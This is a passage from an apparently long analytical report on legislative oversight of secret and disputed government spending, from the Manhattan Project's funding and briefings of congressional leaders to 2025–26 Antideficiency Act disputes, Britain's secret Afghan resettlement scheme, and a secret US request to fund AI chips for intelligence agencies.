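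The large commitments began at the end of that year. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million. The Chief of Engineers, who ran the army's construction work, had already supplied $85 million from his construction funds. Bush recommended that the president ask Congress for the rest, at least $315 million, early in 1943. In the meantime, the Chief of Engineers would sign contracts for more than he had and pay the bills from any funds under his control until Congress provided the money.

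If Congress had refused the $315 million, it would have faced a coercive deficiency. Bush cited no law that exempted the contracts from the Antideficiency Act, and an overseer who saw the recommendation would have asked whether any wartime statute exempted them.

Bush also asked that the government indemnify the contractors against any loss, including deaths and claims brought many years later. None of the cost estimates included this promise. He thought there was a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life within a large area of unknown size. The guarantee had no upper limit, so a reviewer who looked only at the $400 million would have missed what may have been the largest commitment in the document.

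In a letter quoted in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that defending a request for the atomic bomb project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work. Wellerstein finds in Bush's other letters that he also feared no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably right about this, but it was a reason to avoid a vote he might lose and had nothing to do with German spies. When an official cites secrecy, an overseer should consider whether the official also fears losing a vote.

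Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December 1942. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the sum itemised in Bush's report at $500 million, although Bush's own total was $400 million.

### Seven members of Congress

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later recalled that in its early days the War Department gave him money it already had. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) named the two appropriations that paid for the work, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production of Equipment and Supplies". A uranium plant arguably fits the second title, since a bomb is military equipment. Comparing the purchase with the wording of the appropriation exposed the radio construction case, but it might have revealed nothing wrong here.

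The existing money did not last, and Groves needed new funds for the fiscal year that began in July 1944. Roosevelt agreed to let a few members of Congress know what the money was for. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall and Bush met the leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. Stimson reviewed the spending so far, the money left and the likely future needs. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush explained the science. The three leaders approved without reservation and said the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

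According to an account by Groves that Pry quotes, the War Department told Rayburn in advance how it would insert its requests into the bill. Rayburn told McCormack and Martin, and the three told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Four senators also learned the secret: the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

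Seven of the 531 members of Congress knew the purpose of the atomic bomb project, contrary to the common story that Congress knew nothing about it. Pry wrote partly to correct that story, and argues that the leaders played an indispensable role. But their approval had no legal force, because only a vote of both houses can appropriate money. Most of the members whose votes counted in law had agreed not to ask about the project. In 1947 Senator Millard Tydings recalled Marshall asking the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and telling members not to ask why. Tydings said the committee responded by asking whether a billion would be enough. The story may have been embellished in retelling, but it is consistent with what Groves described.

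### Patterson's memorandum

On 25 February 1945 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote to Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that members of Congress were growing restless about the project's size and cost and about being unable to learn anything official about its nature. The project employed 120,000 people, the department was having trouble recruiting, and constituents were telling members about great waste and expensive housing.

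Two weeks earlier the "Expediting Production" account, which Patterson supervised, had run short. The department needed permission to transfer money to the account from other appropriations, so Patterson had to appear before the House subcommittee on deficiencies. In closed session he said the money was for the Manhattan District, the army's name for the project, that the president had ordered the work, and that it was most important to winning the war. When members asked about cost, he told them the department had spent $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee showed no opposition.

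The $1.2 billion figure was probably accurate. Groves reported in April that the project had spent $1,493 million by 31 March and would reach $1,950 million by 30 June, a rate of about $150 million a month. Counting back seven weeks from the end of March at that rate gives roughly $1.25 billion.

Patterson had more trouble with Albert Engel, a member of the subcommittee on military appropriations. A year earlier Engel had wanted to visit the project to check the stories of waste, and Patterson had talked him out of it. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of Representative John Taber. Patterson told the two members that he did not know the nature of the project, but that Bush and other highly qualified people stood behind it. Engel answered that he had a duty to inquire into what the War Department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation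 unless he learned more.

Taber and his colleague Richard Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the department had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Engel indicated that this might satisfy him, though he still wanted to see the site in Tennessee. Patterson recommended the breakdown to Stimson and asked for a decision by Tuesday night, because the House would debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday. He also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of outstanding discretion to visit the two main plants.

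Senator Harry Truman had obtained less information than Engel. His committee, which investigated war spending, had decided to visit the plutonium plant for the bomb near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and in June 1943 Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry until after the war. Truman's committee could embarrass the department but did not write its appropriations. Patterson was probably ready to give Engel figures because Engel sat on a subcommittee that did, and made his threat four days before a debate on money the department needed.

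### What members could still check

| Date | Figure | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | $50–100 million, for separating uranium only | Bush, then Roosevelt |
| December 1942 | $400 million for the whole programme | Roosevelt and a few senior officials |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion spent so far | The House subcommittee on deficiencies |
| April 1945 | $1.49 billion spent by 31 March, and $2.84 billion forecast by June 1946 | Stimson |
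| 1962 | $2.19 billion spent by the end of 1946 | The public, from Groves |

Officials disclosed information mainly when they needed new money. While Groves could use funds the department already had, he did not have to tell Congress anything. When those funds ran short, in 1944 and again in February 1945, officials had to appear before members and give them at least a reason or a total. An overseer of a secret programme should therefore find out how long its current funds will last, because the executive will be most willing to answer questions shortly before they run out.

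Members could also have checked a cost breakdown without knowing the project's purpose. If it had shown $100 million for 20,000 houses at one site, an auditor could have compared the average of $5,000 a house with the price of other wartime housing and learned nothing about uranium. The breakdown would not have shown whether the industrial plants were worth building, but the stories that worried Engel's constituents were mainly about waste.

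Land and labour were hard to hide. Groves's memorandum lists about 59,000 acres in Tennessee and 430,000 in Washington State. Pry writes that the government took the Tennessee land without explanation, paying more than 1,000 residents $34 an acre and giving them three weeks to leave. Both the residents and the workers had representatives in Congress.

Few people knew the project's purpose, and a member of Congress who knew only that it was secret and vital could not ask whether the emergency still existed. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project at the start. On 23 April 1945 Groves reported that there no longer appeared to be any possibility of Germany using one in the war, and that Japan had no prospect of developing one. In the same memorandum he estimated that the project would need another $892 million for the coming fiscal year. He could still justify the project, since he also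 wrote that Japan had always been the expected target and that the bomb should end the war sooner.

It is hard to tell how much the secrecy achieved. Germany and Japan did not learn of the bomb, but Soviet spies inside the project did. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), drawing on the project's official history, counts more than 1,500 leak investigations. The secret got out even though most of Congress did not know it, so excluding members was not enough to protect it. However, Wellerstein cites a biography of Truman that says he worked out something of the project's purpose while he was a senator and told a constituent.

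### Classified budgets today

Congress now has permanent procedures for secret spending. Its committees attach classified annexes to the annual defence and intelligence bills. These annexes list the programmes and amounts that the public versions leave out, and members can read them in secure rooms. The armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees of each house share the oversight.

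The Defense Department requested $89.9 billion for budget lines marked as classified programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, or 10.6% of its total request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The true share may be higher because the public documents may not mark every classified programme. Most of the classified money is in the Air Force's part of the budget. The Air Force department also requested $45.1 billion of "pass-through" money, which other organisations spend, so someone comparing the armed services' budgets could easily overestimate how much the Air Force has to spend.

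In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed moving the pass-through money into department-wide accounts. The administration replied that the effect on national security needed more study, and the final law omitted the proposal. The government now publishes a total for intelligence, as the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended. The request for 2025 was $101.6 billion, including some unclassified money.

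Committee members have less trouble with access than Engel did, but lack of time may be a bigger problem. The Congressional Research Service asks whether members and staff have enough access and time to review classified lines and monitor the spending. A commission on defence budgeting has proposed secure computer systems that would let committees see classified budget requests, reprogrammings and spending data in one place. At present a committee may learn what a programme asked for without seeing how officials later moved the money.

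Intelligence agencies also have emergency powers. Under title 50 of the US Code, they may normally spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised. However, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) can draw on a Reserve for Contingencies after notifying the committees, and agencies can move money to a higher-priority activity to meet unforeseen requirements, again with notice. The questions about standing funds and reprogramming also apply here, but overseers have to ask them in closed session.

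Notice is narrowest for covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president normally reports these to both intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight people, known as the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He must explain in writing why he limited the notice. Within 180 days he must either give all members of both committees access to the report or explain again why he will not.

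These rules improve on the 1944 arrangement, which had no written reasons and no review date. They are weaker in one respect, because no member of the Gang of Eight has to be an appropriator, so a president can satisfy the law without telling anyone who drafts the spending bill. In 1944, two of the seven members who knew about the bomb led the Senate subcommittee that wrote the army's appropriations.

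### Britain's secret resettlement scheme

In February 2022 someone working for the British government released a dataset with details of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. It covered about 18,700 principal applicants. The government discovered the breach in 2023 and went to court to keep the breach secret.

On 1 September 2023 the High Court in London granted a super-injunction, an order that prohibits people from disclosing a matter or the order's existence. The High Court's judgment in *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) records that the order applied to everyone, not only the journalists who had learned of the data breach. The court accepted the Ministry of Defence's view that if news of the breach spread, the Taliban would very probably obtain the data, and many people could die.

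That autumn the government began planning a new scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people in the dataset who were at high risk and did not qualify for the existing one. The new route started in April 2024 (National Audit Office, *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes*, 2026) and stayed secret until the judge lifted the order on 15 July 2025. Voters did not know about it when Britain held a general election in July 2024.

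The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) reports the ministry's July 2025 estimates that about 7,355 people were eligible and that resettling them would cost around £850 million, including money already spent. Nobody could estimate the compensation that people in the dataset might claim. The UK Defence Journal's *MoD data breach could see 27,278 Afghans resettled in UK* notes that the £850 million excludes this compensation and legal costs of more than £2.5 million.

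The National Audit Office did not trust the £850 million estimate either. Its *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach* concluded that the ministry could not determine what it had spent and had not provided enough evidence for the estimate. Quinn, writing for the radio station LBC, explains that the ministry had included the scheme in the wider cost of Afghan resettlement instead of recording it separately. That wider cost is expected to exceed £2 billion between 2021 and 2029, according to Civil Service World's *MPs launch probe into MoD’s Afghan data breach*. Parliament approved the ministry's budget each year without knowing that it contained the scheme.

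By March 2026 the ministry had cut the number of eligible people to 4,926, mainly because it found that many of the others qualified for the older scheme. At the original average of about £116,000 a person, the estimate would fall by roughly £280 million. The taxpayer would save little of that, since most of the people removed from the count would still come to Britain under the older scheme. As with the Pentagon's revaluation of its aid to Ukraine, a committee should check whether a lower total reflects less spending or a change in accounting.

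Ministers informed a few politicians. John Healey told the House of Commons in July 2025 that a minister had served him with the injunction and then briefed him in December 2023, when he was the opposition's defence spokesman. But the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) criticises the ministry for improperly withholding information from Parliament and the National Audit Office. Leaving out the auditors is difficult to defend, because they routinely handle secret material and could have told the ministry in 2024 that it needed a separate record of what the scheme cost.

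The court provided the only regular outside review. Mr Justice Chamberlain considered the secrecy order nine times between October 2023 and February 2025, before a final series of hearings that July, according to the High Court's order in *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others*. He decided in May 2024 to lift it, but the Court of Appeal kept it in force. A review for the government in 2025 changed the outcome by finding little evidence that the Taliban intended a campaign of revenge. According to the law firm Nelsons' *UK Court Ends Gag Order Over Former Afghan Associates Data Breach*, one of Chamberlain's reasons for ending the order was that secrecy would unfairly restrict Parliament's ability to hold the government to account.

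A judge asked to weigh lives against free speech has no reason to ask whether £850 million is a sensible price or which budget it will come from. Those questions were for Parliament, and nobody was asking them on its behalf while the commitment was secret.

### What a briefed member can do

The case for a limited briefing is strongest when disclosure would cause irreversible harm. If the Taliban had obtained the dataset, a later apology to Parliament would not have undone the harm. Bush could have made the same argument about a German bomb. Briefing a few leaders is also better than briefing none, because the executive knew that Rayburn could have refused to put the money in the bill.

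A member briefed in secret can do little with the information afterwards. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret surveillance programme. He complained that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. A member in his position cannot ask an expert whether a programme's cost is reasonable, or explain to colleagues why they should vote against it. The US Constitution protects members from prosecution for revealing a secret in a speech to the chamber, but the chamber can still discipline them.

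The executive, meanwhile, can use a briefing to show its good faith, much as Pry treats the leaders' silence in 1944 as evidence that Congress did its part. The executive may also hold all the records. Groves wrote that officials delivered reports on the bomb to Roosevelt by hand and then returned them to Groves, so that only one set existed. Senator Thomas, who had attended a briefing, had to ask Groves for help in compiling how Congress had paid for the bomb. An archive has catalogued his letter as *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development*.

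A member who accepts a restricted briefing can reduce these problems by setting conditions at the start. The most important is a written note of what officials said, including the amount, the account and the legal power, with a copy in the legislature's own secure storage. Members should also ask for a date on which someone outside the department will review the reason for secrecy, since the British order might have lasted longer without the 2025 review. They should ask for a cleared auditor to join them and do the checking that a member without staff cannot. The auditor will need the department to record the spending under a separate code from the first day, which the British ministry could have done without revealing anything to the Taliban.

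## Stopping, reversing or penalising an unlawful commitment

Good records may prove that a commitment was unlawful, but they cannot stop a payment or recover the money. In the United States, an overseer can try six remedies. The quickest is a committee's objection, which takes days, and the slowest is a criminal prosecution, which nobody seems ever to have brought. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of these remedies. Two were about pay during a shutdown, and the third was about money that Congress had labelled as emergency funding.

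### Three disputed payments

Two weeks into the 2025 shutdown, President Trump directed the Pentagon to pay the troops from funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay, and it used unspent research and development money. A senior official argued in Roll Call's *Trump’s military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending* that pay falls within the research account's purpose because research needs personnel. The official also said that the Antideficiency Act did not bar the payments because the account still held money, and that the president needed a paid military to carry out his duty to defend the country.

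The official also explained why the Pentagon had not used more obvious sources. It could not transfer the research money into the pay account because the law restricts transfers into expired accounts. It also could not use the military money in the 2025 tax and spending law, because the Constitution limits army appropriations to two years and that money is available for five.

*Government Shutdowns* (Stiff and Trout, 2026) explains that some functions may continue during a lapse if other funds remain available. The dispute is about whether research money was available for soldiers' pay. Under the purpose statute, officials may use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress approved. Pay for a sergeant who runs a missile test range might qualify as research spending, but it is hard to see how pay for an infantry battalion does. GAO has long held that when the appropriation for a specific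 purpose runs out, an agency cannot turn to a more general one. Paying soldiers directly from the research account also had the same effect as the transfer that the law prohibited.

If the argument that the account could be used for the spending's purpose fails, so does the argument that the spending complied with the Antideficiency Act. When Congress has barred the use of an account for a purpose, none of the account's balance is available for that purpose.

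Trump used almost the same words in late March 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security had no funding. He ordered the department to pay Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff, who screen airport passengers, from funds with a "reasonable and logical nexus" to the agency's operations. The White House did not say exactly where the money would come from. In *A $10 billion 'slush fund' to pay TSA agents*, Angelo (2026) reports that the budget analyst Bobby Kogan concluded it could only come from a $10 billion fund in the 2025 tax and spending law, which Congress had created to reimburse the costs of supporting the department's "mission to safeguard the borders".

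Zachary Price, a law professor in San Francisco, objected that the administration was treating the fund as money for everything the department does. The order has some support because screeners check passengers on international flights, but they also check passengers on domestic flights.

Kogan put the agency's cost at about $140 million a week, so $10 billion could pay the screeners for about 71 weeks if it were spent on nothing else. Reuters' *Congress struggles to avert US shutdown as Iran war divides lawmakers* (2026) reports that Democrats had cut off the department's funding after immigration agents shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis. Unpaid screeners put pressure on both parties to settle that dispute, and the order relieved much of that pressure.

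The dispute over emergency money began in March 2025, when Congress passed a full-year spending law that labelled more than $12 billion, in 27 appropriations, as emergency requirements. Money with that label does not effectively count towards statutory spending limits. The label is a budget category, and nobody had to show that there was a crisis. The president could accept it only for all 27 appropriations or for none, but on 24 March he accepted 16 and rejected 11. E&E News' *Millions in science funding in limbo after Trump's rejection* quotes the memo in which Russell Vought, the director of OMB, advised him that "None of the spending is truly for emergency needs." The Justice Department, the housing department and NASA then spent money from appropriations he had accepted.

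### Two readings of the spending laws

David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Roll Call that the administration's position is inconsistent. Vought has argued that an appropriation is a ceiling on spending, so a president need not spend all of it. Super said the administration now also ignores the ceiling, by spending money it does not have or using funds for purposes Congress did not intend. He said this would make the appropriations process "essentially meaningless" if it continued. William Hoagland, a longtime Republican budget aide in the Senate, said President Nixon's defiance of spending laws paled in comparison.

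The administration answers that Congress always meant to keep the military fully funded, so using an available account during a lapse carries out that intention. This argument has some merit, since hardly any member of either party wanted the troops to go unpaid. But Congress can want to fund the military and still insist on approving the spending itself. Senator Jerry Moran, a Republican appropriator, made roughly that point when he said that the Constitution requires Congress to do the appropriating.

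Some scholars object to the Antideficiency Act itself. Before 1980, agencies generally kept working through funding gaps and expected Congress to pay later. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti then advised that the Act required them to stop, apart from an orderly shutdown. Axios' *Trump shutdown workarounds test a 150-year-old law* describes two scholars who disagree with that reading. Allen Shoenberger argues that the Act violates the Constitution's requirement of a "vigorous government", and Charles Tiefer would let agencies recall their staff during a long shutdown. Both arguments support letting people work and paying them later, but not paying them from an account that Congress funded for another purpose.

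The critics have the stronger legal argument, but "essentially meaningless" is an overstatement. By July 2026 the Pentagon was cancelling exercises for lack of money, which would have been very unlikely if a president could pay for anything from any account.

### Refusing to spend is the opposite power

Vought's claim about ceilings belongs mainly to a separate dispute over impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has approved. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds may withhold them for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree in that time, the president must release them.

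In 2025 Trump withheld $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. In September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left, he did the same with more than $800 million for domestic programmes. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that GAO considers the tactic illegal.

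Withholding money that Congress appropriated and spending more than it appropriated break different laws, and an overseer who confuses them will ask for the wrong remedy. One decision can involve both, however. For 2025 the Energy Department withheld money from wind and solar energy research, allocating $29.8 million of the $137 million Congress provided for wind and $41.9 million of the $318 million for solar. It also offered $146.5 million for geothermal energy, $28.5 million more than the $118 million Congress had provided. GAO concluded in *Department of Energy* (2026) that the department should report an Antideficiency Act violation to the extent that it had spent more than Congress appropriated.

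### The remedies in order

| Remedy | Who can use it | How long it takes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee objection | Committee leaders and members | Days | None by itself |
| GAO legal decision | GAO, usually at the request of members of Congress | Ten months to several years | Not binding |
| Condition in the next spending law | Both houses, with the president's signature or two-thirds to override a veto | Until Congress next has to pass a spending bill | Binding on the money it covers |
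| Refusal of new money | Either house, or 41 senators | Until the executive runs short | The executive cannot spend what Congress has not voted |
| Lawsuit | Someone the commitment has harmed | Months to years | Binding, but often too late |
| Discipline or prosecution | The agency for discipline, the Justice Department for prosecution | Often more than five years | Punishes an official but does not recover the money |

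### Objecting in committee

Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected to the split of the emergency money three days later. Their letter to Vought (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) quoted the clause that governed the money. Murray's office added that presidents of both parties had for decades accepted such emergency labels in full. The objection had no visible effect on the agencies' spending. Almost 20 months later, GAO confirmed that the president's message had not made the money available.

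The letter still has some value. If the committee that approved the money objects in writing and an official spends it anyway, that official will find it harder to claim later that nobody raised the problem.

Committees have more power when the executive needs something from them. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to approve moving $4.3 billion from training and weapons programmes to more urgent needs. Lawmakers had not acted by 21 July, according to *Pentagon running short on funds, largely due to Iran war* (Gokmen, 2026). They could hold up the transfer by not acting, although the Pentagon had already shifted other money away from training and maintenance.

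### Asking GAO for a decision

A committee or member of Congress can ask GAO for a legal decision, but an outside group can only draw its attention to a problem. *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (2025), a letter from the legal campaign group Democracy Forward, alerted GAO in December 2025 to possible violations during that autumn's shutdown. As of early December 2026, GAO seems not to have published a decision on either the military pay order, which Trump issued nearly 14 months earlier, or the airport screener order, which he issued about eight months earlier.

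GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act* (B-337988, 17 November 2026) found that accepting only some of the emergency labels had not released any of the money. The Justice Department, the housing department and NASA had therefore violated the Act by spending funds before they were legally available. The flaw closely resembles the one GAO found in the airline guarantees of 2001, where officials also acted before the president had sent Congress the right message.

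The decision is correct on the text as GAO describes it, but the result is awkward because the agencies in violation were spending money on things Congress had wanted to fund. The president's refusal of the other 11 appropriations made that spending unlawful, and on GAO's reading he could have made it lawful by accepting them.

The known consequences so far are slight. The Justice Department and NASA left OMB to answer GAO's questions, and the housing department had not replied when GAO issued its decision. Nobody has reported any disciplinary action, although the decision was less than three weeks old in early December.

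Other decisions took between ten months and four years. Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked GAO about the Energy Department on 28 July 2025 and received an answer on 4 June 2026, according to their statement in EIN Presswire's *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding* (2026). GAO ruled in May 2026 on a Homeland Security advisory board from 2022. The delay is partly because GAO asks agencies for the facts and their legal views before it decides.

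An agency can also dispute GAO's finding. In October 2011 GAO found that the White House science office had broken a ban on spending money on certain exchanges with China. Twenty days later the office replied that it had not violated the Antideficiency Act because the Justice Department considered the ban unconstitutional.

GAO may soon change under a new head. Its last permanent head retired at the end of 2025, and Trump has nominated Eric Ueland for the 15-year post. Ueland is the deputy director for management at OMB, the office that gave GAO the administration's legal views on the emergency money. In FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, he promises to fully carry out the job's responsibilities. He has also said that he deliberately did not read GAO's findings against OMB, to avoid prejudging them.

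A Senate committee approved his nomination on 1 December by 8 votes to 7. Thom Tillis, a Republican, has blocked attempts to include him in a group of nominees for expedited approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). If the full Senate confirms him, he will inherit any requests that GAO has not yet answered.

### Writing a condition into the next spending law

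Congress can attach conditions to new money, which bind officials in a way that a committee's letter does not. For several years it had barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its funds to reorganise itself under a particular power without explicit permission. In 2022 the department set up a Disinformation Governance Board by charter. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) concluded that the department broke the ban as soon as the secretary signed the charter, and that it also violated the Antideficiency Act because the ban left no money available for that purpose. A condition therefore gives GAO a clear rule to apply, even if the finding comes years later.

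In December 2026 Congress was negotiating a much larger condition. Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley proposed barring funds for offensive operations against Iran until Congress authorises them. Defensive operations could continue, but the administration would have to notify Congress of them within three days, according to ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran* (2026). In return Democrats would vote for money to replace munitions.

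The limit's weak point is the word "offensive". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican appropriator, called the limit "a fiction" in Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), because the administration classifies everything it does against Iran as defensive. Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants the war to end, thought the draft he had seen was carefully written. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said in The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* that the president's constitutional power to defend the nation makes any such limit hard to enforce.

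Kennedy's account of the bargaining suggests that a ban's specificity is a better test than its label. He said Republicans could accept the general ban but would let the government shut down before they accepted a ban on funds for the naval blockade of Iranian ports. An auditor can tell whether ships are enforcing a blockade. Conditions that name an activity or an account are easier to enforce and harder to win, probably for the same reason.

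### Refusing new money

Democrats could bargain for that condition because the Pentagon was short of money. On 24 June 2026, almost four months into the war, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion. AP's *White House seeks $87.6B from Congress for Iran war costs* (2026) lists $67 billion for the Defense Department, including $21 billion for munitions, $17.3 billion for operations and $12.1 billion for classified programmes. AP names no item for AI software. The request also included $11.1 billion for farmers, $1.4 billion to respond to an Ebola outbreak and $1 billion for Penn Station in New York, the home state of both Democratic leaders.

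The request resembled the one in the coastguard example, since the military had already used many of the weapons that the money would replace. But members could refuse more easily, because much of the $67 billion was for future purchases. Murray said tens of billions would pay for unrelated Pentagon priorities.

Members first used their position to ask for information. *The Pentagon is desperate for funds* (Fox and Ferris, 2026) reports that at a closed briefing in July, Pentagon officials could not give House appropriators meaningful specifics about why they needed the money so quickly. Estimates of the war's cost also differed widely. Vought told lawmakers it had cost about $30 billion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the figure at $37.5 billion, excluding the cost of rebuilding damaged bases. An unnamed official told Semafor that everyone in the administration expected the cost to pass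 $100 billion (*Trump nears war funding crisis as congressional Republicans splinter*).

Congress did not pass the request that summer. House Republicans tried to put $60 billion for the military into a bill that could pass without Democratic votes, but Senate Republicans balked. The stopgap law Trump signed on 2 September kept the government open only until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026). By early December, more than five months after the request, Congress still had not approved the war money, and the munitions part had become a bargaining chip for limits on the war.

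The refusal gave members leverage but did not stop the fighting. The Pentagon kept operating by taking money from training, maintenance and weapons purchases. Sean Parnell, its chief spokesman, argued that the delay would endanger troops in combat. He had an interest in saying so, but the training cuts were real, and soldiers bore the consequences of the political dispute.

The November 2026 election will strengthen this remedy more than it strengthens any other. Democrats will control both houses from January, with large majorities. Murray will lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Rosa DeLauro is expected to lead its House counterpart, according to *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026). Both could already write letters and ask GAO for decisions while in the minority, and as chairs they will also decide which of the president's requests go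 into the bills.

The president can still veto any condition, just as he can veto a resolution to end an emergency. DeLauro has also ruled out forcing a shutdown, because "shutting the government down does not end the war". The pay orders strengthen her argument, since a president who can find money for troops and screeners during a shutdown has less to fear from one.

### Who can sue

To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own that the government's action caused and a ruling could repair. An unlawful payment often causes no such injury. The troops and the screeners benefited from the money, and although every taxpayer lost a little, judges do not normally treat a loss that everyone shares as an injury.

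Members of Congress face a similar obstacle. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because any lost power belonged to Congress as an institution, not to them personally.

Kogan told CNBC that "No one has standing" to challenge the screeners' pay, and that the same had been true of military pay. He is an analyst, and no court seems to have ruled on either order, but he is probably right about most potential plaintiffs. A company that lost a research contract because the Pentagon spent the money on salaries would have a better claim to standing, but it would still have to prove that it would otherwise have had the contract.

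A lawsuit by a chamber of Congress might succeed where suits by individual members fail. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the House could sue over money spent on the border wall without an appropriation. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2021, after a new president stopped the project, so it no longer binds other courts. If Democrats control the House in 2027, it could try the argument again. Until now its Republican leaders have had little reason to sue a Republican president.

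Impoundment cases are easier to bring than cases over unlawful spending, because a charity or university that loses a promised grant has an obvious injury. Judges have blocked some of the Trump administration's funding freezes. The head of GAO can also sue to force the release of withheld money, but that power does not extend to money the executive has spent unlawfully. GAO has not used it against this administration, although it has found a dozen violations of the Impoundment Control Act, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* (2026).

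### Discipline and prosecution

Discipline under the Antideficiency Act can include suspension without pay or dismissal. A knowing and wilful violation carries a maximum criminal penalty of a $5,000 fine and two years in prison. The criminal penalty is more than a century old, but no prosecution under it is publicly known.

One reason is that agencies investigate themselves. They must report violations to the president and Congress, with a copy to GAO, which publishes summaries. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* for 2025 includes a Labor Department violation of $498,095. The department imposed no discipline because it had not identified anyone responsible, and it found no wilful or knowing intent. The Navy also found no such intent in a case that GAO summarised a year earlier, and two managers received an oral admonishment. Prosecutors have little basis for a case once an agency has decided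 that nobody meant to break the law.

The reports also arrive late. The Labor Department reported a September 2017 violation in October 2024. The Agriculture Department reported an October 2018 violation in January 2024, while still disagreeing with GAO that it had broken the law, according to the 2024 edition of the *Antideficiency Act Reports*. Both reports came after the five years that federal prosecutors normally have to bring charges.

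The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, but it answers to the president whose officials broke the law. Super told Axios that this has turned the criminal penalty from a strength of the Act into a weakness, because everyone now understands that nobody will face charges. After the shutdown of 2018–19, GAO found that the administration had acted unlawfully when it kept national parks open and paid tax refunds, and warned that it would treat future violations as "knowing and willful". But GAO cannot prosecute anyone, so its warning would have force only if the Justice Department was willing to act on it.

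A later Justice Department could still prosecute, because the five-year limitation period for the military pay order runs until October 2030 and the next president takes office in January 2029. A conviction would be difficult, though, because the officials could say that they had followed a presidential directive and the advice of government lawyers. Trump could also pardon them before he leaves office.

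## Whether these powers can pay for AI compute and deployment

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for American spy agencies, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was also reprogramming $800 million to get some computing capacity sooner.

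The agencies wanted Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. Without enough of them, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those networks run mainly in Amazon data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones, so Amazon could not quickly convert an existing building.

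Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The $9 billion would have added more than 11% to that, which is hard to do without a vote. The $800 million was only about 1% of the appropriation.

When the Director of National Intelligence moves money to a higher-priority activity, the Director must take less than $150 million, and less than 5% of intelligence funds, from any one department or agency in a year unless its head agrees. If the Director used this power, the $800 million came from at least six departments or agencies, unless some of their heads agreed to exceed those limits. The committees would have received notice in secret. The Times did not name the programmes that lost the money, so a cleared member should ask which they were.

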